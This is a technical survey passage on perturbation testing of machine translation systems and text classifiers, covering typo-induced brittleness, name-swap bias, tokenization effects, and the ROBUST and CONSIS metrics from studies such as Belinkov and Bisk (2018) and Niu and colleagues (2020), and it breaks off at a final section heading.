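# Perturbation tests of machine translation and text classifiers: brittleness and unintended bias

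## What a perturbation test is and how its results are scored

In a perturbation test, researchers make a small, controlled change (the perturbation) to a text, such as transposing two letters or replacing a name or number, and compare a language-processing system's outputs for the two versions. They have applied such tests heavily to machine translation systems and text classifiers. Machine translation systems turn a sentence in one language (the source sentence) into a sentence in another. Text classifiers score a text, for example for sentiment (how positive or negative it is) or toxicity (how likely it is to count as abuse), and companies use these scores to sort reviews and moderate comments. In translation, the tests have mostly exposed brittleness, meaning that a small change, such as a typing error a human reader would barely notice, can spoil the translation of the whole sentence.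 In classifiers, they have mostly exposed unintended bias, meaning that the score depends on a feature of the text that should not affect the task, such as whose name is in it.

The method comes from software engineering, where testers have called it metamorphic testing since 1998. It is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct output. To check whether a translation is correct, someone who knows both languages has to read it or write a correct one for comparison. But if a sentiment classifier labels a passenger's message neutral, then labels it negative after "thanks" is changed to "thakns", testers can tell that at least one label is wrong without knowing which.

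### The procedure

A typical test runs like this:

1. Choose the inputs. These can be real sentences, or template sentences: artificial ones with a slot into which names or identity words go.
2. Fix a rule for changing them, such as "misspell one word in ten" or "replace the pronoun with a name".
3. Run the system on the original and the perturbed version, with everything else the same. For a language model that includes the instruction telling it what task to do.
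4. Compare the outputs, either with each other or with a correct answer.
5. Average over many inputs.

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from Finnish. A translation system rendered "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" as "It certainly seems very likely", which is right. With one wrong letter, *tumtuu* for *tuntuu* ("seems"), the output became "It will probably darken quite probably". (The Finnish for "darkens" is *tummuu*, again one letter away, which is presumably where the darkening came from.)

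A case like this shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is, so studies average results across inputs, though not all in the same way. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark of language models, takes the worst result over several variants of each input before averaging across inputs. A model that answers nine of ten variants of a question correctly scores 0 on that question by this method and 0.9 by a plain average, so robustness figures from different studies are often not comparable.

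The rule in step 2 also matters. For misspellings, the main distinction is between synthetic noise, which a program generates, and natural noise, which people produce. Niu and colleagues created synthetic noise by giving each word a one-in-ten chance of losing, gaining or changing a letter, and took natural noise from collections of user-generated text. Synthetic noise allows exact control over the amount of damage, and there is always a clean version of each sentence. Natural noise is closer to what users type, but it also contains grammar errors and emojis and often has no clean version, so it is harder to tell what caused a bad translation. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that both kinds make neural translation worse.

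### What should happen to the output

The comparison in step 4 only means something if the tester has said beforehand what ought to happen. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write this as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the system, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the relation between the two inputs (say, "$x_2$ is $x_1$ with a typo") and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The system fails when the inputs satisfy $\mathcal{R}_i$ but the outputs don't satisfy $\mathcal{R}_o$. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers, leaving out papers that dealt only with bias. Nearly all tests of translation and classification use one of three expectations about the outputs.

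In most perturbation tests, the output should stay the same. A review that calls the cabin crew "lovley" should get the same sentiment label as one that calls them "lovely", and a complaint about Erin should get the same label as an identical complaint about Sharon. The typo is a meaning-preserving perturbation because a human reader still understands the text the same way. The name swap is a counterfactual perturbation because it changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

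In translation, a perturbation should often change the output, but only in the corresponding place. If "The train leaves at 7" is changed to say 9, only the numeral in the translation should change. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing tool based on this expectation, which replaces one noun, adjective or number at a time. The expectation is hard to check automatically because grammar can require other words to change too. "My brother is tall" is *mon frère est grand* in French, but "my sister is tall" is *ma sœur est grande*, so the words for "my" and "tall" change along with the noun. A tester therefore has to allow some additional differences and decide how much is acceptable.

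Finally, some edits require the output to change. In an example from Niu and Bansal's *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018), "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" call for different replies from a technical-support chatbot. Niu and Bansal also negated the main verb of users' messages. One chatbot's replies still matched the answers to the original messages about as well as before (5.94 against 6.06 on their measure for technical verbs, not a significant difference). A steady score would be a good result after a typo, but after negation it suggests that the chatbot was ignoring the word "not". For translation, *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called PatInv, which swaps in a word with a different meaning, or deletes a meaningful word, and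 reports an error if the translation comes out identical.

Tests of this last kind are rarer, partly because it is hard to write a general rule that reverses meaning. They are useful because a classifier that labelled every text "neutral" would pass every test in which the output should stay the same. More generally, comparing two outputs can't reveal a mistake that occurs in both. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, ordinary testing against labelled answers caught more faults than perturbation did.

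The expectation is also an assumption, and it can be false for a given sentence. Deleting or changing a letter can produce another real word, as when "not" becomes "now". Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) swapped famous names in online comments in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, and the models violated the expectation in 18% of cases on average. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only around 60% were real faults. That ratio may not hold for other tests, but a raw failure count is better read as a count of possible faults.

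### Why one wrong letter can matter so much

A neural translation system is a network that learns from millions of sentences paired with their translations (29.3 million pairs for English and German in Niu and colleagues' experiments). One part converts the source sentence into numbers, and another generates the translation from them, piece by piece. Many people now also ask large language models to translate. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of general text.

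A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually subwords, and the network looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each piece. The most common method of building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. As a result, common words end up as single pieces, while rare ones are split into several. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which may be one piece or two ("dog" and "s") depending on the tokenizer.

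A misspelling is in effect a very rare word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which the tokenizer keeps as a single piece. Inserting a stray *e* makes "youneg", which the tokenizer can split into "you" and "neg". The network then receives the vectors for a pronoun and an unrelated fragment, neither of which suggests youth. It can recover the word only from the surrounding sentence or from similar misspellings in its training data. A tokenizer built from web text may well have a piece for "teh", because that typo is so common, but "youneg" is too rare to have one. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a model has to learn separately that each sequence of pieces produced by misspelling a word still stands for that word.

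How a tokenizer splits text affects a model's robustness, at least in models of about a billion parameters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models of this size that differ only in their tokenizers, and tested them on questions with typos, odd characters and similar changes. The models with two unconventional tokenizers were substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers. One of the two works on single bytes, so it never has to break up a familiar piece. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split. This is weaker evidence that splitting causes errors, because inputs with split words also contain rarer words.

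It isn't decisive, however. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition ("a young swan" for "cygnet"), using only definitions that each model had answered correctly without typos. They then put one typo in the most important word of each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion parameters, and to 95% for the largest, with 27 billion. The larger model compensates for most of the typo's effect, but not all of it.

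### Scoring a translation

Researchers can rarely afford to have people judge thousands of translations, so they use automatic scores. Most of these compare the output with a human translation, called a reference. Three automatic scores are common in this field.

BLEU, from 2002, counts shared word sequences:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

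where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and the first factor penalises an output whose length $c$ falls short of the reference length $r$. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The Finnish sentence shows how crude it is. The reference was "It certainly seems probable", and the correct output, "It certainly seems very likely", shares no four-word sequence with it. That makes $p_4$ zero and the whole score zero, the same as for the nonsense about darkening. For this reason researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, where BLEU is more informative.

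chrF does the same with sequences of characters, typically one to six long. It combines the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, and gives the latter more weight. A word with the wrong ending therefore earns partial credit, which suits languages like Finnish with many endings. It rewards resemblance rather than meaning, though: against the reference's "probable", the misplaced "probably" scores well and the perfectly good "likely" scores almost nothing.

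COMET is a neural network trained to predict the ratings that people give to translations. It can score "likely" as a fair rendering of "probable", which neither of the counting methods can do. Its inputs are the source sentence, the output and, usually, a reference, so a tester has to decide whether to supply the clean or the misspelled source, and that choice can affect the score.

Any of these scores can measure either robustness or consistency. Robustness is how much of its quality the system keeps when the input is perturbed, found by scoring both outputs against the reference. Scoring the two outputs against each other measures consistency and requires no reference. A system can be robust without being consistent, since a sentence may have several good translations.

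### Scores and labels in a classifier

A classifier's output is easier to compare, but there is a catch in how the score becomes a decision. The system computes a number $f(x)$, for instance a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold $c$. In the notation of Prabhakaran and colleagues the label is

$$y(x) = \mathbf{I}[f(x) \geq c]$$

which equals 1 ("toxic") if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A comment that scores 0.7 stays up on a site with a threshold of 0.8 and comes down on a site with a threshold of 0.6.

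The simplest summary of a perturbation test is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes. Users notice label changes, but the flip rate does not show how far the scores moved. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, note that a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change in the model's output but does not flip the label at a threshold of 0.5. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. The flip rate therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the threshold as well as on how far the perturbation moves the scores. Testers can instead report the score changes directly, or they can require both kinds of change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted a failure only if the label changed and the predicted probability moved by more than 0.1.

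### Brittleness and bias

Ribeiro and colleagues tested both typos and name swaps on messages to airlines. Swapping two neighbouring letters made Google's commercial sentiment classifier fail in 10.2% of cases, and swapping one person's name for another made it fail in 15.1%. Microsoft's classifier failed in 5.6% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. The two tests used the same software, texts and definition of failure, and differed only in the rule for changing the input. This is the main reason why studies of brittleness and bias use the same tool.

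Sometimes a single result shows both brittleness and bias. In July 2019, Sun and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "Men do good research in computer science", and the Chinese output said that men do "very good" research. When they replaced "Men" with "Women", the output said that women do "a lot" of research. The result shows brittleness because replacing "Men" changed the translation of "good", and it shows bias because the translation praised men's research but not women's.

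Brittleness and bias require different evidence. Brittleness is judged by how much quality is lost, while bias depends on whether an irrelevant attribute affects the result at all, and in which direction. A classifier that always scored sentences with women's names 0.02 lower than the same sentences with men's names would flip very few labels, so it would look robust despite being biased. Conversely, a classifier whose scores vary widely with each new name but favour no group is brittle. Swapping names also misses some unfairness, because edited copies of one group's texts don't reproduce all the ways in which another group's texts differ. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* therefore also compares accuracy across groups.

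Name swaps are also hard to read as evidence of bias, because nobody can change an attribute in a text without changing the wording too. Yang and colleagues make this problem central to their argument. If "Anna" is replaced with a name that is rarer in the training data, the tokenizer may split the new name into three pieces where "Anna" was one. If the score then drops, the cause could be the group that the name suggests or the same sensitivity to unfamiliar pieces that turned "seems" into "darken".

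## Scrambled letters and typing errors: the 2018 experiment by Belinkov and Bisk

Much of the research on typing errors in machine translation goes back to *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk misspelled the input of three neural translation systems in five ways, and translation quality fell sharply each time. The paper appeared online in November 2017 and at the ICLR conference in 2018, so later work usually dates it to 2018. Some months earlier, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) had reported similar losses in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, but they tested only synthetic noise, while Belinkov and Bisk also tested natural noise.

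Newer designs have long since replaced the systems Belinkov and Bisk tested. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, cite evidence that later models such as GPT-4 handle even heavily garbled text well, so the scores below are outdated. The experiment still matters because later studies borrowed its design, including its use of far more noise than ordinary text contains.

The idea for the experiment came from an internet meme, which claims that people can read jumbled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. This is only partly true. Matt Davis, a researcher at Cambridge, notes that jumbling the inner letters slows readers by about 11%, and that replacing letters or moving the outer ones slows them more. Still, a German speaker who didn't know the meme had no trouble translating a jumbled German version of it for Belinkov and Bisk. In February 2018, Google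 Translate's version included the phrase "the utterance and the lukewarm boorstbaen stmimt".

### Three systems, five kinds of noise

All three systems translated into English. Nematus, a toolkit behind some of the best entries in translation competitions of the time, worked on subwords from byte-pair encoding, while char2char read and wrote single characters. For both, Belinkov and Bisk used ready-made German and Czech models. They trained the third system, charCNN, themselves on transcripts of TED talks, and it was the only one they tested on French. It builds a vector for each word with a convolutional network, whose learned filters slide along the word and respond to particular sequences of letters. The test sentences, roughly 800 to 1,400 per language, also came from TED talks.

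The researchers changed the source sentences by one of five rules:

- Swap: exchange two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last alone (*noise* becomes *nosie*).
- Middle random: shuffle everything between the first and last letters (*nisoe*).
- Fully random: shuffle all the letters (*iones*).
- Keyboard: in every word, replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard (*noide*).
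- Natural: replace every word that appears in a list of real mistakes, picking at random if the list has several for that word.

The French mistakes came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, and the Czech mistakes came from essays by non-native speakers. The German mistakes came from both Wikipedia revisions and learners' writing.

These are the BLEU scores for German into English:

| System | Clean | Swap | Middle random | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural |
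|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |

On German, one letter swap per word lowered Nematus's BLEU score from 34.22 to 3.39, and natural errors lowered it to 10.68. Keyboard errors lowered it even more than swaps, probably in part because they also affect short words like *der* and *ist*, which the swap rule leaves unchanged. On French, charCNN's score fell from 42.54 to 10.52 with swaps and to 17.42 with natural errors.

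The results in the fully random column are weak evidence of brittleness, because such tests depend on the text remaining understandable to a human reader. Belinkov and Bisk call the condition extreme, and their one human translator worked from a text that kept the first and last letters of each word in place.

Reading single characters gave only a partial advantage. With no subwords to break up, char2char kept more of its score than Nematus did (19% against 10% with swaps, 42% against 31% with natural errors). But char2char also has filters that respond to sequences of letters, and a swap in the middle of a word disrupts every sequence that includes either letter. Heigold and colleagues found the same partial advantage at a lower error rate. With a 5% chance of a swap at each letter, their subword system fell from 31.6 to 19.8 BLEU and their character-reading system from 30.7 to 25.0. The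 advantage also appears in sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole sentences. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) replaced 10% of characters at random, and a character-level model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while three subword models kept 49% to 55%.

To test whether a spelling checker would help, Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with natural errors through Google Translate, corrected them with Google's spelling checker, accepting its first suggestion each time, and translated them again. French scored 43.3 BLEU on clean text, 16.7 with errors and 21.4 after correction. German scored 38.7, 18.6 and 25.0. In Czech, correction lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, because the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first was often wrong. The weak recovery in French fits the kinds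 of mistakes on the French error list. Many were wrong homophones or verb endings, which are often correctly spelled words, so a checker that examines words one at a time would miss them.

### How much noise is realistic?

The experiment altered a large share of the words. The synthetic rules changed every word they could, and the natural-error rule replaced 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

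Ordinary text has far fewer errors than this. In *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) introduced a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations, and ran spelling checkers over it and some older test sets. In English, they counted 0.2 spelling errors per 100 words in news text, 0.6 in online discussions of the news and 2.2 in the Reddit comments, which they had selected for being noisy. French Reddit comments had 4.6, a figure that is too high because the French checker seemed to count proper names as mistakes. So although the French "natural" condition used mistakes that people had really made, it had at least nine times as many misspellings per 100 words as noisy French social media.

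Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, measured what happens at lower doses, using TED talks and similar lists of real mistakes. Their system was a newer design, a transformer that read words through character filters. From German it scored:

- 34.20 BLEU on clean text
- 32.73 with 2.4% of words misspelled
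- 27.93 with 9.7% misspelled
- 12.49 with 39.4% misspelled

That is a loss of about 0.6 BLEU for each percent of words misspelled, over the whole range. The loss is similar for French and Czech (roughly 0.4 to 0.7). There is no sign of a threshold below which errors are harmless or above which translation quality suddenly collapses.

At the error rate of noisy English Reddit comments, this system would lose about 1.5 BLEU on average, compared with almost 22 at the rate Belinkov and Bisk used. The German test sentences were about 19 words long, so if errors fall at random, a rate of 2.4% puts at least one error in a bit over a third of them. Those sentences account for the whole loss, roughly 4 BLEU each, though this is a crude calculation because BLEU doesn't really divide up this way. A company translating a million forum posts might reasonably not care about the average loss, but someone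 translating a single message with a typo in it would be affected more than the average suggests.

I therefore think the 2018 table is good evidence that these systems couldn't handle misspelled words, but poor evidence of how badly they served ordinary users.

Some real texts are this damaged, though. Chaoui and Khoury (2025), in *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, cite a study in which software for reading ancient texts got as few as 62% of characters right. They added artificial gaps, look-alike letters and swapped adjacent letters to the training data for their Coptic translator to imitate worn manuscripts and faulty scans.

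### Ignoring the order of letters

Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. The first was to make the system blind to letter order, by representing each word as the average of its letters' vectors:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the letters of the word $w$ and $e(c)$ is the learned vector for the letter $c$. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every scrambling of a word gets the same vector as the word. This model, which they called meanChar, scored 34.26 BLEU on French whether or not the words were scrambled. charCNN scored 8 points higher on clean text, but only 9.71 when the middle letters were shuffled.

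That meanChar works at all is a little surprising, since it represents *listen* and *silent* as the same word. Sperduti and Moreo counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts with about 1.1 million distinct words. Only 1,372 of these words collide with another when the first and last letters stay fixed, compared with 13,904 (1.3%) when all the letters can move, as in meanChar.

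That second figure understates the problem, because the colliding words include very common ones such as *who* and *how*. Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences in a corpus of around 100 million words. Telling them apart must therefore depend mostly on context. Sperduti and Moreo tested this by blanking out colliding words and having BERT, a Google language model from 2018, choose which candidate fitted the gap. It chose correctly about 97% of the time, although the rest of the sentence was unscrambled, which made the task easier than translating a fully scrambled text.

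Averaging protects only against reordered letters, and meanChar's French score dropped to 4.27 with keyboard errors. On Czech, it scored 3.73 even without noise. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the language's complex word forms may be the reason.

### Training on noisy text

The second remedy was to misspell the training text too, while leaving the English translations as they were. (A related method, subword regularisation, varies how the training text is cut into pieces instead of changing the spelling.) Here is charCNN on German again, with different training texts:

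| Noise in training | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Fully random | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Mix of all three | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

The system recovered almost completely on the kind of noise it had trained on but usually gained nothing on other kinds. One exception was that training on words whose letters were fully shuffled also helped it handle swapped letters.

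Each kind of noise probably makes a different clue unreliable, and the system learns to stop using that clue. When Belinkov and Bisk inspected the filters after training on shuffled words, they found nearly uniform weights, which made the network roughly equivalent to meanChar. Such a network can handle any reordering, but a keyboard error changes which letters are present, and a system that ignores order has less information to use when one letter is wrong. Its score on keyboard errors fell from 6.40 to 3.00.

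Training on natural errors probably taught the system the particular misspellings on the list. The training and test texts drew on the same list, so some of the test errors had already appeared in training. The method also replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the correct spellings of those words never appeared in the training text. This may well be why the system's score on clean text fell by 9 points.

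None of the synthetic noise prepared the system for natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand and found that 34% spelled the word as it sounds (*Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*) and 32% left out letters (*Babysiter*). Their four synthetic rules never add or remove a letter, so the synthetic training text had no examples of omitted letters.

### Why synthetic noise worked in 2019

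Karpukhin and colleagues got a better result with a different method. They left 60% of the words in the training text unchanged and gave each of four changes a 10% chance: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting one or swapping two neighbours. They drew fresh errors on every pass through the data, so most words appeared in both correct and incorrect versions during training. Natural errors appeared only in the test.

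At the highest rate of natural errors, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss the errors had caused. French recovered 28% of its loss and Czech 21%. Scores on clean text rose or fell by less than 1 BLEU. Heigold and colleagues had already found almost no loss on clean text. With half the training sentences left clean, their character-reading system scored 30.6 on clean text instead of 30.7.

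Karpukhin and colleagues also removed the ingredients one at a time. Without deletions the German score fell by 8.4 points, and without insertions by 4.5. Substitutions were worth 3.1 and swaps only 0.3. This goes a long way towards reconciling the two papers, since Belinkov and Bisk had trained on shuffles and substitutions and left out the two most useful changes. (The systems differed too, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

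Karpukhin and colleagues also tried the same training on the Reddit comments in MTNT, but the benefit disappeared. BLEU scores fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English.

This doesn't contradict their main result. The 20% to 50% recovery came from texts where a quarter to a half of the words are misspelled. With 1.6% to 3.3% misspelled, which is closer to MTNT, the same training changed the scores by −0.12 in Czech, +0.22 in German and +1.15 in French. There was little to regain, so even a perfect remedy for typos would have changed the MTNT scores only slightly.

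Reddit comments are also hard to translate for reasons other than typos. Michel and Neubig list slang ("tbh"), spoken forms ("wanna"), words from other languages ("This is so kawaii"), jargon and emojis. A system trained on random deletions may learn that *whle* is probably *whale*, but it can't learn from them what "tbh" stands for. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out that MTNT has no cleaned-up versions of the comments to compare with, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from each source.

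*Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues, 2019) supports the view that style matters more than spelling here. Its French–English system, trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, scored 14.42 on MTNT. Further training on parliamentary text with random spelling errors, grammar errors, swear words and emoticons lowered the score to 13.53. The researchers then used two models to translate clean French sentences into English and back, with a tag to make the output resemble Reddit. Training on the result raised the score to 20.49. The two models had been trained on MTNT's training data, so part of the gain must come from real Reddit language reaching the system indirectly. Training the original system directly on about 20,000 real Reddit examples gave 23.74. Adding the same examples after the random-error training gave 25.05, so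 the artificial errors may have helped once the system was also trained on real ones.

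## Separating sensitivity from translation quality: the 2020 study by Niu and colleagues

A system may get a better BLEU score on noisy text because it is less sensitive to noise, or just because it translates better, even though it loses as much to noise as other systems do. Niu and colleagues at Amazon proposed two measures to tell these explanations apart.

They illustrate the problem with two imaginary systems. System A scores 40 BLEU on clean text and 38 on noisy text, while System B scores 37 on both. Someone who has only noisy text to translate should choose A, because 38 is more than 37. But A is the more sensitive system, since noise costs it two points and costs B nothing. To capture this, Niu and colleagues divide the noisy score by the clean one:

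$$\text{ROBUST} = \frac{\text{TQ}(y'_\delta,\, y)}{\text{TQ}(y',\, y)}$$

Here $y'$ is the translation of the clean sentence, $y'_\delta$ is the translation of the perturbed one, and $y$ is the reference. TQ is any score of translation quality; Niu and colleagues used BLEU. System A gets 38/40 = 0.95 and System B gets 37/37 = 1.

According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), most papers simply compare the scores with and without errors. The advantage of a ratio is that a loss of two points means more for a system that starts at 10 than for one that starts at 40. (A later measure, COMET-slope, instead tracks how fast quality falls as the share of misspelled words rises.)

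The second measure, CONSIS, is a score for consistency, in which the translation of the clean sentence takes the place of the reference:

$$\text{CONSIS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta, y'), \quad b = \text{BLEU}(y', y'_\delta)$$

CONSIS is the harmonic mean of two BLEU scores between a pair of outputs, with each output serving once as the reference. It uses both scores because BLEU can change when the output and the reference are swapped. For example, if one output is "The train leaves at seven" and the other adds "in the morning", using the longer one as the reference gives a score of 55. Every word sequence in the shorter one matches, but BLEU penalizes its length. With the shorter one as the reference, the score is 52 because the extra words don't match anything. CONSIS is 53 in either order.

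Perfect consistency guarantees a ROBUST of 1, because identical outputs have identical quality. Similar outputs can still differ in quality. For example, "It certainly seems very likely" and "It certainly seems very unlikely" have a CONSIS of 67 but opposite meanings.

### Splitting the same word in several ways

Niu and colleagues used these measures to test subword regularisation, the training method that varies how a tokenizer cuts words into pieces. Ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) cuts a given word the same way every time. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) point out in *BPE-Dropout* that, as a result, many common letter sequences almost always occur inside longer pieces, so the network rarely sees them as separate pieces and learns little about them. A typo can break up the longer piece and leave the network with those fragments.

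The idea of varying the cuts comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. "Hello world" can be Hell/o/world, H/ello/world or He/llo/world, and to a network these are different inputs. Kudo's method gives every piece $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$ based on how common it is, and scores a whole split $\mathbf{x}$ by multiplying them:

$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i)$$

During training, the program draws a split at random with probability proportional to $P(\mathbf{x})^\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ makes unusual splits more likely. Niu and colleagues call this method SentencePiece.

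BPE-Dropout gets a similar effect from ordinary BPE by skipping each possible merge, usually with probability 0.1. "Unrelated" may then stay whole or be split into un/relat/ed, un/rel/ated or u/n/relate/d. After training, the system returns to the standard splits.

The network therefore has to learn that many different sequences of pieces stand for the same word, which it also needs to do to handle typos. There is some evidence that it learns more about fragments this way. Provilkov and colleagues looked up the pieces whose vectors were most similar to that of "comptroll". These included "icial", "supervis" and "yugosl" after ordinary BPE training, and "comptroller" and "controlled" after BPE-Dropout.

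Their test on misspelled text also shows why ROBUST is useful. With one word in ten misspelled, their English–German system scored 26.03 BLEU with BPE-Dropout and 24.45 with BPE, a lead of about 1.6. But BPE-Dropout was already 0.6 ahead on clean text, so over a third of the lead did not come from handling typos better. The ROBUST ratios are 0.93 for BPE-Dropout and 0.89 for BPE.

### What the ratio adds

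Niu and colleagues trained systems to translate English to and from German, French, Finnish and Japanese, using each of the three ways of splitting words. They misspelled each source word with a probability of 0.1. In a separate test, they changed about half the sentences to all upper case, all lower case or a capital at the start of every word. The scoring ignored case, so a system lost points only if the changed capitals led it to choose different words.

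The results for English to German, with ROBUST and CONSIS as percentages, were:

| Splitting method | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelled | ROBUST, misspelled | CONSIS, misspelled | ROBUST, changed capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 39.70 | 29.38 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| SentencePiece | 39.85 | 31.87 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 84.1 |
| BPE-Dropout | 39.65 | 33.13 | 83.6 | 70.7 | 88.4 |

BPE, BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece are equally good on clean text, but misspellings lower BPE's score by 26% and BPE-Dropout's by only 16%. BPE-Dropout had the highest ROBUST in all 15 comparisons (eight with misspellings and seven with changed capitals, since Japanese has no capitals). SentencePiece came second in all but one, where it was effectively tied with BPE.

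These results are strong evidence that varying how words are split reduces sensitivity to these two perturbations. They are weaker evidence that a new measure was needed to show this, because plain BLEU on the perturbed text also ranks BPE-Dropout first in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When systems have the same BLEU on the original text, the ratio ranks them in the same order as BLEU on the perturbed text.

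The ratio matters more when the two systems score differently on clean text, as they do for English to Japanese. On misspelled text, BPE scored 19.82 and SentencePiece 19.85, but their ROBUST values were 81.7 and 87.7 because SentencePiece scored lower on clean text (22.63, against 24.28 for BPE). SentencePiece is less sensitive here, but BPE is the better choice because it does just as well on misspelled text and better on clean text. *Deterministic Reversible Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2024) has a similar case. Its best system and BPE-Dropout scored 34.98 and 35.00 on noisy German, but the ratios are 0.92 and 0.96 because its system was 1.4 BLEU better on clean text. ROBUST is therefore useful for testing whether a training method reduces sensitivity, but it can mislead someone who is choosing a system.

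ROBUST values from different studies are also hard to compare. For English to German with BPE and one word in ten misspelled, ROBUST is 0.89 when calculated from the figures of Provilkov and colleagues and 0.74 when calculated from those of Niu and colleagues. The two groups used nearly the same rule for misspelling, but their test sets differed, as did their amounts of training data (4.5 million and 29.3 million sentence pairs, respectively). Provilkov and colleagues also put all their text in lower case. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

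### Consistency as a stand-in

If CONSIS predicts ROBUST, testers can do without reference translations. To test whether it does, Niu and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words from 5% to 20% and the share of sentences with changed capitalization from 30% to 90%. Within each language pair, the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98.

Part of this correlation arises because more noise lowers both measures, so they would move together across noise levels even if CONSIS were poor at telling systems apart. Comparing the three systems at a fixed noise level is a better test, and there both measures gave the same ranking in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This is good support for using CONSIS to compare similar systems on the same language pair, but CONSIS doesn't work for comparisons across pairs. With misspellings, the BPE system for English to Japanese was less consistent than the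 one for English to German (54.8 against 60.6) but more robust (81.7 against 74.0).

All of these results come from synthetic noise. On text with natural noise, Niu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from varied splitting. For French to English, the BPE, BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece systems had BLEU scores of 45.84, 45.84 and 45.94 on the Reddit comments in MTNT, and 30.96, 31.28 and 31.44 on Foursquare reviews. For English to French on Reddit, BPE was slightly ahead. No system was clearly best after further training on similar text either. The comparison uses only BLEU because ROBUST and CONSIS both need a clean version of each sentence, which the Reddit comments don't have.

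Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained the common natural misspellings. Another likely reason is that the Reddit comments contained too few misspellings for the difference to show, which also limited Karpukhin and colleagues' gains on MTNT. In Niu and colleagues' synthetic test for English to French, misspelling one word in ten lowered BPE-Dropout's score by 2.7 BLEU less than it lowered BPE's. At the 2.2 errors per 100 words found in English Reddit comments, this advantage would shrink to roughly 0.6 BLEU, while the margin of error on each Reddit score was about 0.9.

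### Scoring perfectly with bad translations

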